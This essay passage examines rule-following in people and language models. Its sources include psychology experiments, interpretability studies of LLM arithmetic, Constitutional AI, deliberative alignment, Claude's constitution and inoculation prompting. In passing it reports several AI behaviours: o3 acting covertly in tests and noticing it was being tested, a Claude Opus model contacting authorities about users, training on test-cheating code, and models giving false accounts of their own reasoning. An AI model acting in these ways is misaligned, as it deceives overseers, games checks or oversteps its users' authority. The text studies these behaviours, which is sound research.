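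Going by a rule rather than by likeness seems to take effort. *Effect of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization* reports two experiments, with 32 and 148 people, on problems where a rule and surface likeness give opposite answers. Suppose that in every case so far, two foods together have had the opposite effect to each food alone. Now two new foods each cause a rash. By the rule, a patient who eats both will be fine, but judging by the meal's likeness to each food alone, the patient will get a rash. People who could give the problem their full attention went by the rule, while those doing another mental task at the same time went by likeness.

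Some people keep using a rule even when they would do better without it. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* describes an experiment by Ell and Ashby in which each person classified 2,400 items. The best strategy would have been right 69 per cent of the time, but it was hard to put into words. About 70 per cent of the participants in the relevant conditions appeared to use a simple rule about one feature, which could be right at most 56 per cent of the time.

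Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe how people who meet the same problems repeatedly come to retrieve the answers instead of computing them. The reader who looked up the definition of quaddition for her first exercises, and later wrote 5 straight away, would be an ordinary case of this. She may still have to go back to the definition for a new problem, because she has no answer to retrieve.

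Even someone who consults a rule has to recognise the features it names. Brooks and Hannah (2006) discuss the diagnostic rules that medical students learn, which describe only loosely what each symptom looks like. Rules that described every form a symptom could take would be too long to teach from, so students have to learn from patients what counts as an instance. This is an example of Wright's minor premise problem. In *Rules and similarity*, Hampton argues that people in general apply even explicit rules by likeness, and that it is a mistake to oppose rules and likeness.

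Psychologists disagree about how people learn categories. Ashby and Casale hold that people use separate systems to learn them by rule and by similarity, while Tenenbaum treats both kinds of learning as special cases of a single kind of statistical inference. The two models of rule-following do not depend on which view is right, because even a single system could consult a stated rule on one occasion and respond directly on another.

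### Invented words and the past tense

Children add grammatical endings to words they cannot have heard before. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children between four and seven a drawing of a creature, told them it was a "wug", and then showed them two. About nine in ten said "wugs". Only about a third said "tasses" for two of a thing called a "tass", although nearly all could say "glasses". The children evidently had something more general than a list of plurals, but it did not yet cover every word the adult rule covers.

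The English past tense became the test case for whether people apply a rule when they follow a pattern. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn verbs into their past tenses. It had no stated rule and used the same connections for "walked" and "came". It did fairly well on verbs outside its training list, and for a time in training it produced forms like "comed", as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the childlike errors came from a sudden change in the list of training verbs, that the network produced bizarre forms such as "membled" for the past of "mail", and that it could not distinguish "ring" from "wring", which sound alike but have different past tenses. Pinker later argued that people retrieve irregular forms from memory and add "-ed" by a rule. Much of the original criticism no longer applies to networks in general.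 In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network learns both kinds of verb almost perfectly. Within a year, though, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks matched people's judgements of invented verbs less well than it had seemed, and that the match varied between training runs. So a system can learn the past tense without a separate rule for regular verbs, but researchers still dispute whether people do.

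Neither answer would show that speakers interpret anything. Pinker's rule is an operation in the speaker's mind, and a child can say "wugs" without being able to state the rule, let alone consult it.

### What made the answers wrong

These studies are evidence against two accounts of how people apply rules. The first, that people who know a rule always work from its words alone, cannot explain the misleading twins or the misleading gaps. The second, that people only respond as their practice with similar cases has led them to, cannot explain how they reject kinds of figures they have never had to reject before.

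The experimenters all knew the correct answers in advance. Thibaut and Gelaes counted "Digger" as an error because the rule on the sheet of paper was that two features make a Builder. A sceptic could describe the same answer as a correct application of another rule, "two features make a Builder, unless the animal looks just like an old Digger". The people in Allen's experiments would reject that description, since they usually saw that they had made a mistake. Their reaction is good evidence of which rule they were trying to follow, but the answer would have been wrong even if they had never noticed the error.

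The order of operations determined which answers were right, whatever most students answered. When the spacing was misleading, the students misjudged nearly half of the equations that depended on that order. If every one of them had accepted w+n × r+k = r+k × w+n, it would still have been false by the convention they were trying to apply. But the convention itself could change, since, as Landy and Goldstone remark, nothing in mathematics requires multiplication to come first. If mathematicians everywhere began to group symbols by the gaps between them, and taught and corrected their pupils accordingly, the same marks would come to express a true equation.

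## How trained networks carry out a rule

Researchers can record a neural network's activity, change some of it and see whether the answer changes, whereas psychologists have to infer how someone applied a rule from mistakes and response times. Many researchers have studied networks doing addition, because every sum has a known answer and it is easy to write sums that the network was not trained on.

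### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. The activity of a single unit in such a network is hard to interpret because the unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. They therefore built a replacement for part of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. Then they worked out which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced an answer.

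Researchers found that a trained network adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

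Neither path carries a one. But if the estimate had come out at 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets if she forgets to carry. Someone who saw only that answer could not tell which method produced it.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature. The activity of one feature raises the activity of another. Despite the name, nothing in the network has to read a table, any more than in Fodor's processor.

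The same feature is active in texts that contain no plus sign. One such text is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so the reference should end with 1995, which the network predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This experiment resembles secretly swapping the pictures in the table of the builder's assistant. Here the swap changed the result, so the network depends on an intermediate step. That step represents the last digits of two numbers rather than the rule, so it is not an interpretation in the strict sense. Similarly, a person who notes that 6 and 9 make 15 is not restating what "+" means.

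### The model's account of its sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The likely explanation, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums in its head without such guidance.

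Like Wittgenstein's painter, who pointed to his sample only afterwards, the model gave a method it could have used. That method justifies the answer, since anyone who doubts that it is 95 can check by carrying the one, but it is not what caused the answer. The mismatch is therefore a reason to distrust the model's descriptions of its own workings, but not a reason to think that its answer was a guess.

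People also give false accounts of why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position, and when the experimenters asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered.

People can often report more of their steps in a sum than this model could, but they can't report how they produce a trained response. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by the school method may say "carry one" to herself and remember this a moment later. If a friend interrupts her after the first column, she can tell him that she has written 5 and is carrying 1. But if he asks how she got 15 from 6 and 9, she may have nothing to report, because she learned that sum by heart.

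Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published examples are among these successes. Even then, they say, it captures only a small part of the mechanism. The best evidence that they have found something real is that changing a feature, as with *Polymer*, changed the answer as predicted.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

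In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion by studying individual units, or neurons, in four open models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest, Llama 3 70B, has about 70 billion weights. They found that the models add using a "bag of heuristics", a large number of partial rules that each narrow down the answer, rather than using a general method like the one children learn or recalling sums from their training text.

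The paper's running example is 226 − 68, which is 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Suppose a second neuron makes numbers ending in 8 more likely, and a third does the same for numbers between 140 and 165. The first two both raise the likelihood of 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 is also raised by the third. None of these neurons performs the subtraction, and the model gives the correct answer because their combined effect makes it the most likely.

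About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons there, were enough to reproduce most of the model's success at a given arithmetic operation. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of them to a recognisable pattern, such as a range of results or an even first number. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model could still solve most of the affected sums because other partial rules also supported the right answer.

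The model had more relevant neurons, on average, for the sums it got wrong than for the sums it got right, but for the wrong ones those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This kind of mistake is quite different from misreading a rule or losing one's place in it.

In the terms used earlier for siblinghood, the network represents addition tacitly at most. Its partial rules together make it give sums, but no neuron stands for addition. This fits learned seeing better than consulting a rule, since the signs "226 − 68 =" produce an answer without any further expression of the rule in between. It also makes it hard to say what would count as the network going on in the same way with much larger numbers. But Nikankin and colleagues point out that Llama 3 receives every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it never gets 226 as the digits 2, 2 and 6, which the school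 method requires. A model that receives one digit at a time might work differently.

The partial rules work across notations. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems in symbols, as short stories and as Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that served all three forms. Accuracy still varied with the form. Llama 3 8B solved 97 per cent of multiplications in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in stories.

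When a model could solve a sum in one form but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This repaired over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same machinery for each form and that the machinery is sometimes in the wrong state. The evidence for shared machinery is good, but it is less clear why the state was wrong, because these neurons act just before the answer and copying their activity may largely copy the answer itself.

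Researchers still lack a unified understanding of how language models carry out arithmetic, according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

### Giving the network the rule

The models discussed so far were given only the sum. In October 2026 Barman and colleagues reported results for prompts that also state a rule for adding, much as the people who sorted Builders and Diggers had their rule on a sheet of paper.

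Their rule works from right to left and keeps a record of what remains of each number, the carry, and the digits of the answer so far. At each step, the model must add the carry to the last digits of the two numbers, write the last digit of the result in front of the answer, and remove the last digit of each number. For 95 + 17, the first step gives 5 + 7 = 12, so the model should write 2, carry 1, and go on with 9 and 1. The next step gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so it should write 1 and carry 1. No digits remain, so it puts the carried 1 in front and gets 112.

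Barman and colleagues tested models on adding 100 pairs of numbers at each length, from 5 digits to 35 in steps of five. Each model had to write out the record after every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, got 90 per cent of the five-digit sums right and 39 per cent of the 35-digit ones. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 per cent to zero.

Much of the fall in Qwen's score could be due to longer sums giving more chances for a slip. Suppose someone adding on paper has the same small chance of a slip in every column. If she gets 90 per cent of five-digit sums right, she should get 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right, because these have seven times as many columns. Qwen's 39 per cent is not far from that, given that there were only 100 sums at each length. Llama did much worse than the 0.82⁷, or about 25 per cent, expected of a person who matched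 its 82 per cent on five-digit sums.

The written records are stronger evidence. Of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. Barman and colleagues print one of its attempts, at 55900 + 40560:

| Digits still to add | Correct answer so far | What Qwen3-32B wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 55900 and 40560 | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| 5590 and 4056 | 0 | 0 |
| 559 and 405 | 60 | 00 |
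| 55 and 40 | 460 | 000 |
| 5 and 4 | 6460 | 0000 |
| none | 96460 | 00000 |

It then added an unnecessary step with a carry of 1, so its record came to 100000. On the next line it gave the correct sum, 96460.

Qwen was a typical case. In tests of up to 50 digits, it removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. But it got the carry right in only 49.4 per cent, about as often as if it had written the same carry every time, and the new digit in 14.2 per cent. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own written record of the steps. According to an appendix to the paper, no record was correct even under looser scoring, which seems inconsistent with the figure of 24. On either count, most of the correct answers did not come from the steps Qwen had written down.

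A teacher who saw this in a pupil's exercise book would conclude that the pupil can add but had not used the method on the board, and the same seems true of Qwen. Its correct sums accord with addition and may well come from partial rules like those in Llama. But the records show that it was not following the procedure it had been given, although it wrote as if it were. Stating the procedure did have some effect, since at 35 digits Qwen got only 26 per cent right when it had to give the sum straight away and 14 per cent when it planned its own steps. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers helped it keep the columns aligned, but the experiment did not test this.

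The working a model writes out sometimes contributes to its answer. In another of their tests, Barman and colleagues stated a criterion from geometry, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked models to apply it to 500 cases. Qwen3-32B was right in 62.0 per cent of cases and gave a sound derivation in 61.6 per cent, so almost every correct answer came with correct working. OLMo 2 32B, another open model, was right in 57.4 per cent but gave a sound derivation in 17.6 per cent.

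### The limit of the training examples

Accuracy falls more sharply when a network is tested on sums slightly longer than those it was trained on. Barman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B further on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It then got 94 per cent of new sums of that size right, but only 0.1 per cent of sums with 16 or 17 digits. If it had only been making occasional slips in individual columns, it should have scored around 90 per cent on the longer sums.

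A network like this has in effect learned a function that, like quus, agrees with addition up to a threshold and departs from it afterwards. Unlike quus, which gives a definite answer beyond its threshold, the network gives scattered wrong ones. Giving networks more information about the structure of numbers raised the threshold or made accuracy fall more gradually beyond it. When a version of Qwen with 0.6 billion weights received markers showing which digits belonged in the same column, it got 73 per cent right at one or two digits beyond its training examples and 34 per cent at three or four. Without the markers, it got none right.

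### Having a formula and applying it

Barman and colleagues also separated finding a rule from using it. They took 214 school problems and wrote a partner for each, with a new story and new numbers but the same structure. In one school problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. If a, b, c and d stand for these numbers, her income is (a − b − c)d. In the partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 for tests, and sells the rest for $17 each. The same formula gives (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

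The model first had to find the formula for the problem about Janet's eggs and then, in a separate prompt, apply the formula it had found to the partner problem about the laboratory. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems and applied it correctly in 181 of these. Barman and colleagues then changed the partner problems so that the largest number in each had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B again found 191 correct formulas but got only 90 answers right. Llama 3.1 70B found the right formula in over 85 per cent of cases but solved only 2.3 per cent of the problems with large numbers.

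The cause seems more ordinary than Boghossian's problem of getting from a general rule to the case in hand, though the failure looks similar. Qwen still solved only 45 per cent when it received the large numbers with their letters and did not have to use a formula of its own. Multiplying 13-digit numbers without a calculator was probably the obstacle, as it would be for most people. An accountant can grasp (a − b − c)d even if she cannot work it out in her head for numbers in the trillions. Still, the experiment shows that a correct formula is weak evidence that the model will give correct answers.

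### Invented languages

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Many people have since used the phrase for the view that these models only reproduce statistical patterns in strings of symbols. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, argue against a strong version of this view. They described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. The rules required text that would be very improbable given the patterns of ordinary writing.

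In the hardest task, models had to translate English into a string of digits and punctuation marks. The digit 3 stands for a pronoun, 7 for a father, 8 for a cat, 9 for the verb "to be" and 0 for the space between words. A 5 makes a person female but puts a verb in the past tense. A 4 marks possession after a pronoun, and a 6 marks it after other words. An exclamation mark adds "happy" to the verb. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!, where 354 is "her", 756 is "mother's" and 95! is "was happy". A model cannot get this right by swapping each word for a fixed digit, because the meaning of a 5 depends on what it follows.

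Zimmerman and colleagues ran each of five set-ups 50 times and scored how closely the output matched the correct translation, with 1 being a perfect match. Qwen3-32B had a median score of 0.65 when it could write out its thoughts before answering, and it sometimes got the translation exactly right. The next best was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 0.06. OLMo 2 and a base version of Llama 3 scored 0.

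Other tasks gave broader results. In one, GPT-4o was given a list of rare letter pairs such as "qw". When the instructions were to write a story in a language made of these pairs, they made up about 57 per cent of the letter pairs in a typical story. When the list was the same but the instructions were to write in ordinary English, they made up 0.2 per cent. So the model was responding to the instructions about the list, not just repeating unusual letters it had seen.

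The exact translations are hard to explain by patterns of neighbouring symbols. Zimmerman and colleagues searched several large collections of training text and found nothing resembling the task. They looked only at outputs and do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do. They also avoided tasks that involve counting or mathematics, so their results do not contradict those of Barman and colleagues. A model can sometimes apply a new rule to a short sentence but fail to apply a familiar one reliably to long numbers.

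The two studies used the same Qwen model, and together they suggest that written steps matter when the model has no trained response to a task. Qwen had none for the digit language, like someone who has only just read the definition of quaddition, and it did far better when it could write before answering. For five-digit sums it had one, and its answers mostly didn't depend on the steps it wrote. This is only a hypothesis, since Barman and colleagues had turned off Qwen's thinking mode and prescribed a format for the steps. They could test it by teaching a model an unfamiliar operation, letting it practise, and checking whether its answers gradually stop depending on what it writes.

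### Running a program for a sum

The arithmetic tests used open models of up to about 70 billion weights, working without tools. The strongest systems of late 2026 write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step, and they can run a program to do a long sum. The failures at 35 digits are therefore weak evidence of which sums such a system will get right, though they are relevant to what a trained network does when it has to answer on its own. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may extend what a model can do. They consider this consistent with their argument because a tool adds something that examples of use did not supply.

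Suppose a user asks a model to add two 35-digit numbers. The model writes a line of Python that adds them, another program runs it, and the result goes into the model's context. Python can add whole numbers of any length that fits in memory, so 35 digits are no harder than five. Is the model interpreting the request, or seeing what the request calls for?

Writing the line of Python is interpretation in the strict sense, because it replaces "the total of these two numbers" with another expression of the same instruction. Like other interpretations, it can go wrong. In Python, 68 + 57 is 125, but if the program has stored the two numbers as text, the plus sign joins them and gives 6857. The model therefore has to read "+" correctly in the code as well.

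A model could first write a plan in English and then turn the plan into code, but it has to produce some symbols without interpreting anything further, because otherwise each interpretation would need another. That step is closer to learned seeing. Reading code can work in the same way. The Llama models that Naganna and colleagues tested answered Python problems without running a program, and they used much the same neurons as for prompts of the form "a + b =".

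As in Fodor's example, the computer executes the line by replacing it with simpler instructions until the circuits can act on them directly, which involves no learned seeing.

Computer-checked proofs divide the work in a similar way. The network proposes steps, and a checker, a program with fixed rules of inference, accepts or rejects each one. If the checker works properly, an accepted proof accords with those rules no matter how the network found it. But someone must first express the theorem in the checker's formal language, which is again interpretation. The checker can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician had in mind.

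## How language models apply written instructions

A proof checker applies its fixed rules the same way every time, but most instructions to language models are in ordinary language, and people can disagree about what they require. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer tenants' questions by text message, and gives it the standing instruction "Answer in one sentence". One tenant asks what "sublet" means. Another asks for ten numbered steps for bleeding a radiator. A third pastes in her lease and asks whether she can move out in March. Clause 4 lets her, but later clauses set a notice deadline, charge a fee and make her deposit depend on finding a new tenant. "Yes, clause 4 lets you leave in March" would be true but misleading, and any summary short enough for one readable sentence would leave out something she needs to know.

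### Predictions for the three requests

If the language model consults an account of what the instruction means, its replies depend on what that account contains. If the account is "write exactly one sentence, whatever the question", the model will define "sublet" in one sentence, put the ten steps into one very long sentence, and give the tenant with the lease a misleading one-sentence summary. It will do something else only if the account includes an exception, such as one for requests that specify their own format.

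If training has taught the language model to take the instruction a certain way without interpreting it, its replies depend on the cases in its training. It will still define "sublet" in a sentence, because it has had plenty of practice with short definitions. For the radiator request, training has taught it both to be brief after "one sentence" and to write a list after "ten numbered steps", so the reply depends on which response is stronger. The tenant with the lease will probably get a warning if people who rated similar replies preferred those with a warning, and may otherwise get a plain yes.

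A single reply cannot show which account is right. If the tenant gets a warning, the language model may have applied an exception, or it may have responded the way it was trained to respond to similar questions. Experimenters learn more by changing the instruction and seeing which replies change.

| Change | What consulting predicts | What learned seeing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a clarification, such as "Requests for lists are exempt" | Replies to all requests for lists change, even unusual ones, and other replies stay the same | Replies change most for familiar kinds of list, and some unrelated replies may change too |
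| Adding worked cases | The cases help by making the rule clearer, so it matters little whether a new request looks like them | The cases help most with requests that look like them |
| Rewording without a change of meaning | Replies stay the same | Replies may change, especially if the new wording is unusual |
| Asking for reasons before the reply | The reply follows from the reasons, and changes if someone edits them | The reasons may sound right, but editing them often makes no difference to the reply |

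These predictions are for pure cases, and a real language model may fit one column for some instructions and the other for others. Clarifications are a weaker test than they seem, because post-training includes many clarified instructions and a language model could have learned to respond directly to the familiar ones. A better test would be an exception that nobody has had reason to write before, such as "Requests that mention copper are exempt". The invented digit language was a test of this kind, and Qwen's occasional success with it favours consulting.

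### Rules that only the teachers read

Developers can train a model to follow a rule without showing it the rule. Suppose raters compare two replies to the radiator request, and most prefer the list to the enormous sentence. Post-training then makes replies like the list more likely. The raters may have worked from a written guideline that exempts lists, but only their verdicts affect the weights. This is much like the teaching in §208 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where the teacher lets the pupil go on or holds him back.

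Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives part of human raters' job to a model that reads written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the answer. Developers then train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a judge model decides which of two answers fits a principle better, and these choices guide further training.

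The critic and the judge are given the written principle, but the model that finally answers users need not be. It may have learned from them to respond directly to requests that they handled by consulting the principle.

### Teaching a model to recall the policy

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method for teaching a model to recall a written policy and reason from it before answering. Researchers gave a model a request and the relevant part of a safety policy, and had it write reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model, which also had the policy, picked out the good examples. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy in its context. Finally, they rewarded answers that the judge scored highly against the policy, without showing the judge the reasoning.

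OpenAI later applied the method to other rules. In September 2025, together with the testing organisation Apollo Research, it reported that it had trained its o3 model to reason from a short set of principles against acting covertly. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the model also became more likely to mention that it might be in a test, which may account for part of the fall. A month later OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for classifying content. Developers supply the policy in the model's context each time, so they can change it without retraining the model.

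A model trained by deliberative alignment resembles the clerk who remembers the guidance notes and works from them. But the model's recall of the policy is itself a trained response, and the model has to apply the recalled text without recalling further instructions for applying it. Reasoning that cites a policy also does not show that the policy determined the answer, since most of Qwen's correct sums did not come from the steps it had written down. Researchers could test whether the policy determined the answer by changing a line of the recalled policy halfway through the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes to match.

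### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-purpose Claude models. The company treats the document as the final authority, and all its other guidance and training should be consistent with it. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

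Most of the document Anthropic published in January 2026 sets out considerations for Claude to weigh and the reasons for them. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of giving them rigid checklists. In a post introducing the document, Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. It keeps some as "hard constraints" on especially high-stakes behaviour, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons. It does not use rules everywhere because a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

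The constitution also gives a reason based on what a model learns from a rule. A developer who trains a model to follow a rule cannot choose exactly what the model will learn from that training. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This could affect its behaviour in other conversations.

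The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear rules. But he adds, in an excerpt on the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that it often gives concrete help with interpretation, such as definitions, examples and a ranking of priorities. Where the January 2026 text needs interpretation, it instructs Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging by its wording, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions.

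A model that weighs reasons in this way might consider why the company wants one sentence. If the company just wants short text messages, the model could tell the tenant that her lease allows a move in March under conditions that need a longer answer, and offer to send one. That reply is a single sentence and does not mislead her.

The distinction between rules and judgement is separate from the distinction between consulting a text and learned seeing. A model may exercise judgement by weighing written considerations one by one, which is close to consulting. It may also have learned a hard constraint so thoroughly that it refuses a request about biological weapons without recalling any text.

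### Measuring disagreement about a rule

He and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to play a robot that operates a lift and must follow Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The robot has heard that the city is under lockdown because of a deadly virus, but a couple who seem unaware of this insist on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good. People could disagree about whether the law required either decision.

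To measure such disagreement, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, a list of short statements very different from the current document. They reworded each principle as a requirement on a single response. For each rule, five open language models then received real conversations between users and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's response complied.

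Let p be the share of judges who say that a response complied. For yes-or-no verdicts, the measure of disagreement is the entropy

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a single dissenter gives 0.72 and two dissenters give 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the response is, for example, a pancake recipe.

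The figure of 20 rules sounds worse than it is, because a conversation counts even if only one of the five judges dissents. If each judge went against the usual verdict at random in 13 per cent of conversations, at least one would dissent in about half of them (1 − 0.87⁵). Random lapses are a less plausible explanation for the two worst rules, because each judge would have to go against the usual verdict in about a third of conversations to reach 85 per cent.

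The judges also differed in how broadly they read a rule. He et al. told them to read each rule either narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose, and selected conversations where the two readings led to different verdicts. They then checked which verdict each judge gave without this guidance. On average, all five leaned towards the broad reading, but most leaned towards the narrow one for a few rules, such as the rule against offending non-western cultural traditions. Changing the judge in constitutional AI may therefore produce a different model from the same written rules.

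Anthropic had reported that, in tests, a Claude Opus model sometimes tried to contact the authorities about users who were doing something very immoral. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest that a broad reading of one principle might explain this behaviour. The principle asked for responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting wrongdoers could seem a way to comply. The longer paper acknowledges that it is difficult to draw a causal link.

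### What made the judges agree

He and colleagues gave the judges 12 strategies for interpreting rules, based on legal practice and including the narrow and broad readings. They tested the strategies on 5,000 conversations with five of the rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no guidance. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

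This result suggests that guidance can be useful despite the regress of interpretations. Each strategy is another text that the judges could read in different ways, but they read it similarly enough to agree more often about the rule.

The other method was to rewrite the rule. One language model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording 12 times, once for each strategy. The procedure kept wordings that reduced disagreement among the 12 verdicts. In a second version, the researchers trained the rewriting model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. Disagreement fell most for a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity", from an average of 0.413 to 0.033 on the 5,000 conversations. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each selected revision, most found no substantial change in meaning.

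Another rule originally required a response to "respect everyone's privacy", among other rights. It was revised to require that the response not infringe on anyone's privacy, and disagreement among the judges fell from 0.345 to 0.096. The two wordings apply differently to ordinary conversations, though most people would treat them as much the same. A pancake recipe plainly doesn't infringe on anyone's privacy, but it is unclear whether it respects everyone's. So the judges may agree more because the new rule requires less of a response.

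A low score does not show that a rule is good either. Judges would agree perfectly about a rule that every response obeys, or one that no response could obey. He and colleagues accept that their method makes verdicts more consistent but does not guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended. The company could remove all disagreement about its instruction by defining a sentence as a string of words with one full stop at the end, but the tenant would still get a misleading answer.

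### The same examples with and without an instruction

Suppose the company now trains its language model further on a thousand good answers to tenants, all one sentence long. These examples fit both the rule "always answer in one sentence" and the rule "answer in one sentence when asked to". If every example includes the instruction "Answer in one sentence", the model may learn to be brief mainly when someone asks. Developers can use this effect to keep a model from picking up unwanted habits from its training examples. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and two groups reported on it in October 2025.

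Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 school mathematics problems with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. One copy received the examples with an instruction to respond in Spanish, another with an instruction to use capitals, and a third with only "You are a helpful assistant". They then tested all three without the Spanish or capitals instructions, using the same helpful-assistant prompt in some tests and adding "Be concise" in others.

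| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals | English in capitals ("Be concise") | Spanish without capitals ("Be concise") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about language or capitals | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Respond in Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The copy without a special instruction learned both habits, so it mostly wrote Spanish in capitals, which the table does not count. The other two tended to show only the habit that their instruction had not mentioned, even though none of their training examples was in English capitals or ordinary Spanish. The results also depended on the test's wording, since adding "Be concise" more than doubled the rate of English in capitals. The instruction to speak Spanish also made GPT-4.1, a larger model, worse at learning to use capitals.

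In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on more practical problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that cheat. For example, a program meant to square numbers might return 9 every time because the test checks that 3 gives 9. They added instructions to cheat in this way during training, then removed them afterwards. The model then cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a copy trained on the same programs without such instructions. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before training, although every program it had trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned correct Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

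They also sketch a mathematical explanation. Suppose that training continues until the model shows a trait as strongly as the examples do. Let E be the strength of the trait in the examples, and B its strength in the untrained model when the instruction is present. Let k be the share of a change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. On those prompts, the trait then changes by

k(E − B)

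If the examples score 80 on a brevity scale and the untrained model scores 20, training without an instruction adds 60 points. If the instruction alone raises the untrained model's score to 80, nothing remains to learn, and the model still scores 20 on ordinary prompts after training. If a weaker instruction raises the score only to 50, training adds 30 points when k is 1. When Wichers and colleagues measured eight traits in GPT-4.1 mini, k was generally close to 1.

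The formula also predicts side effects. Researchers tried to teach a model empathy while using an instruction to keep it from learning playfulness, and it learned neither. Playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already produced much of the empathy the examples were meant to teach. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar account in terms of probabilities, in which the instruction "explains away" the unwanted trait. The more probable the instruction makes a response, the less training has to change the model's general tendencies to fit it.

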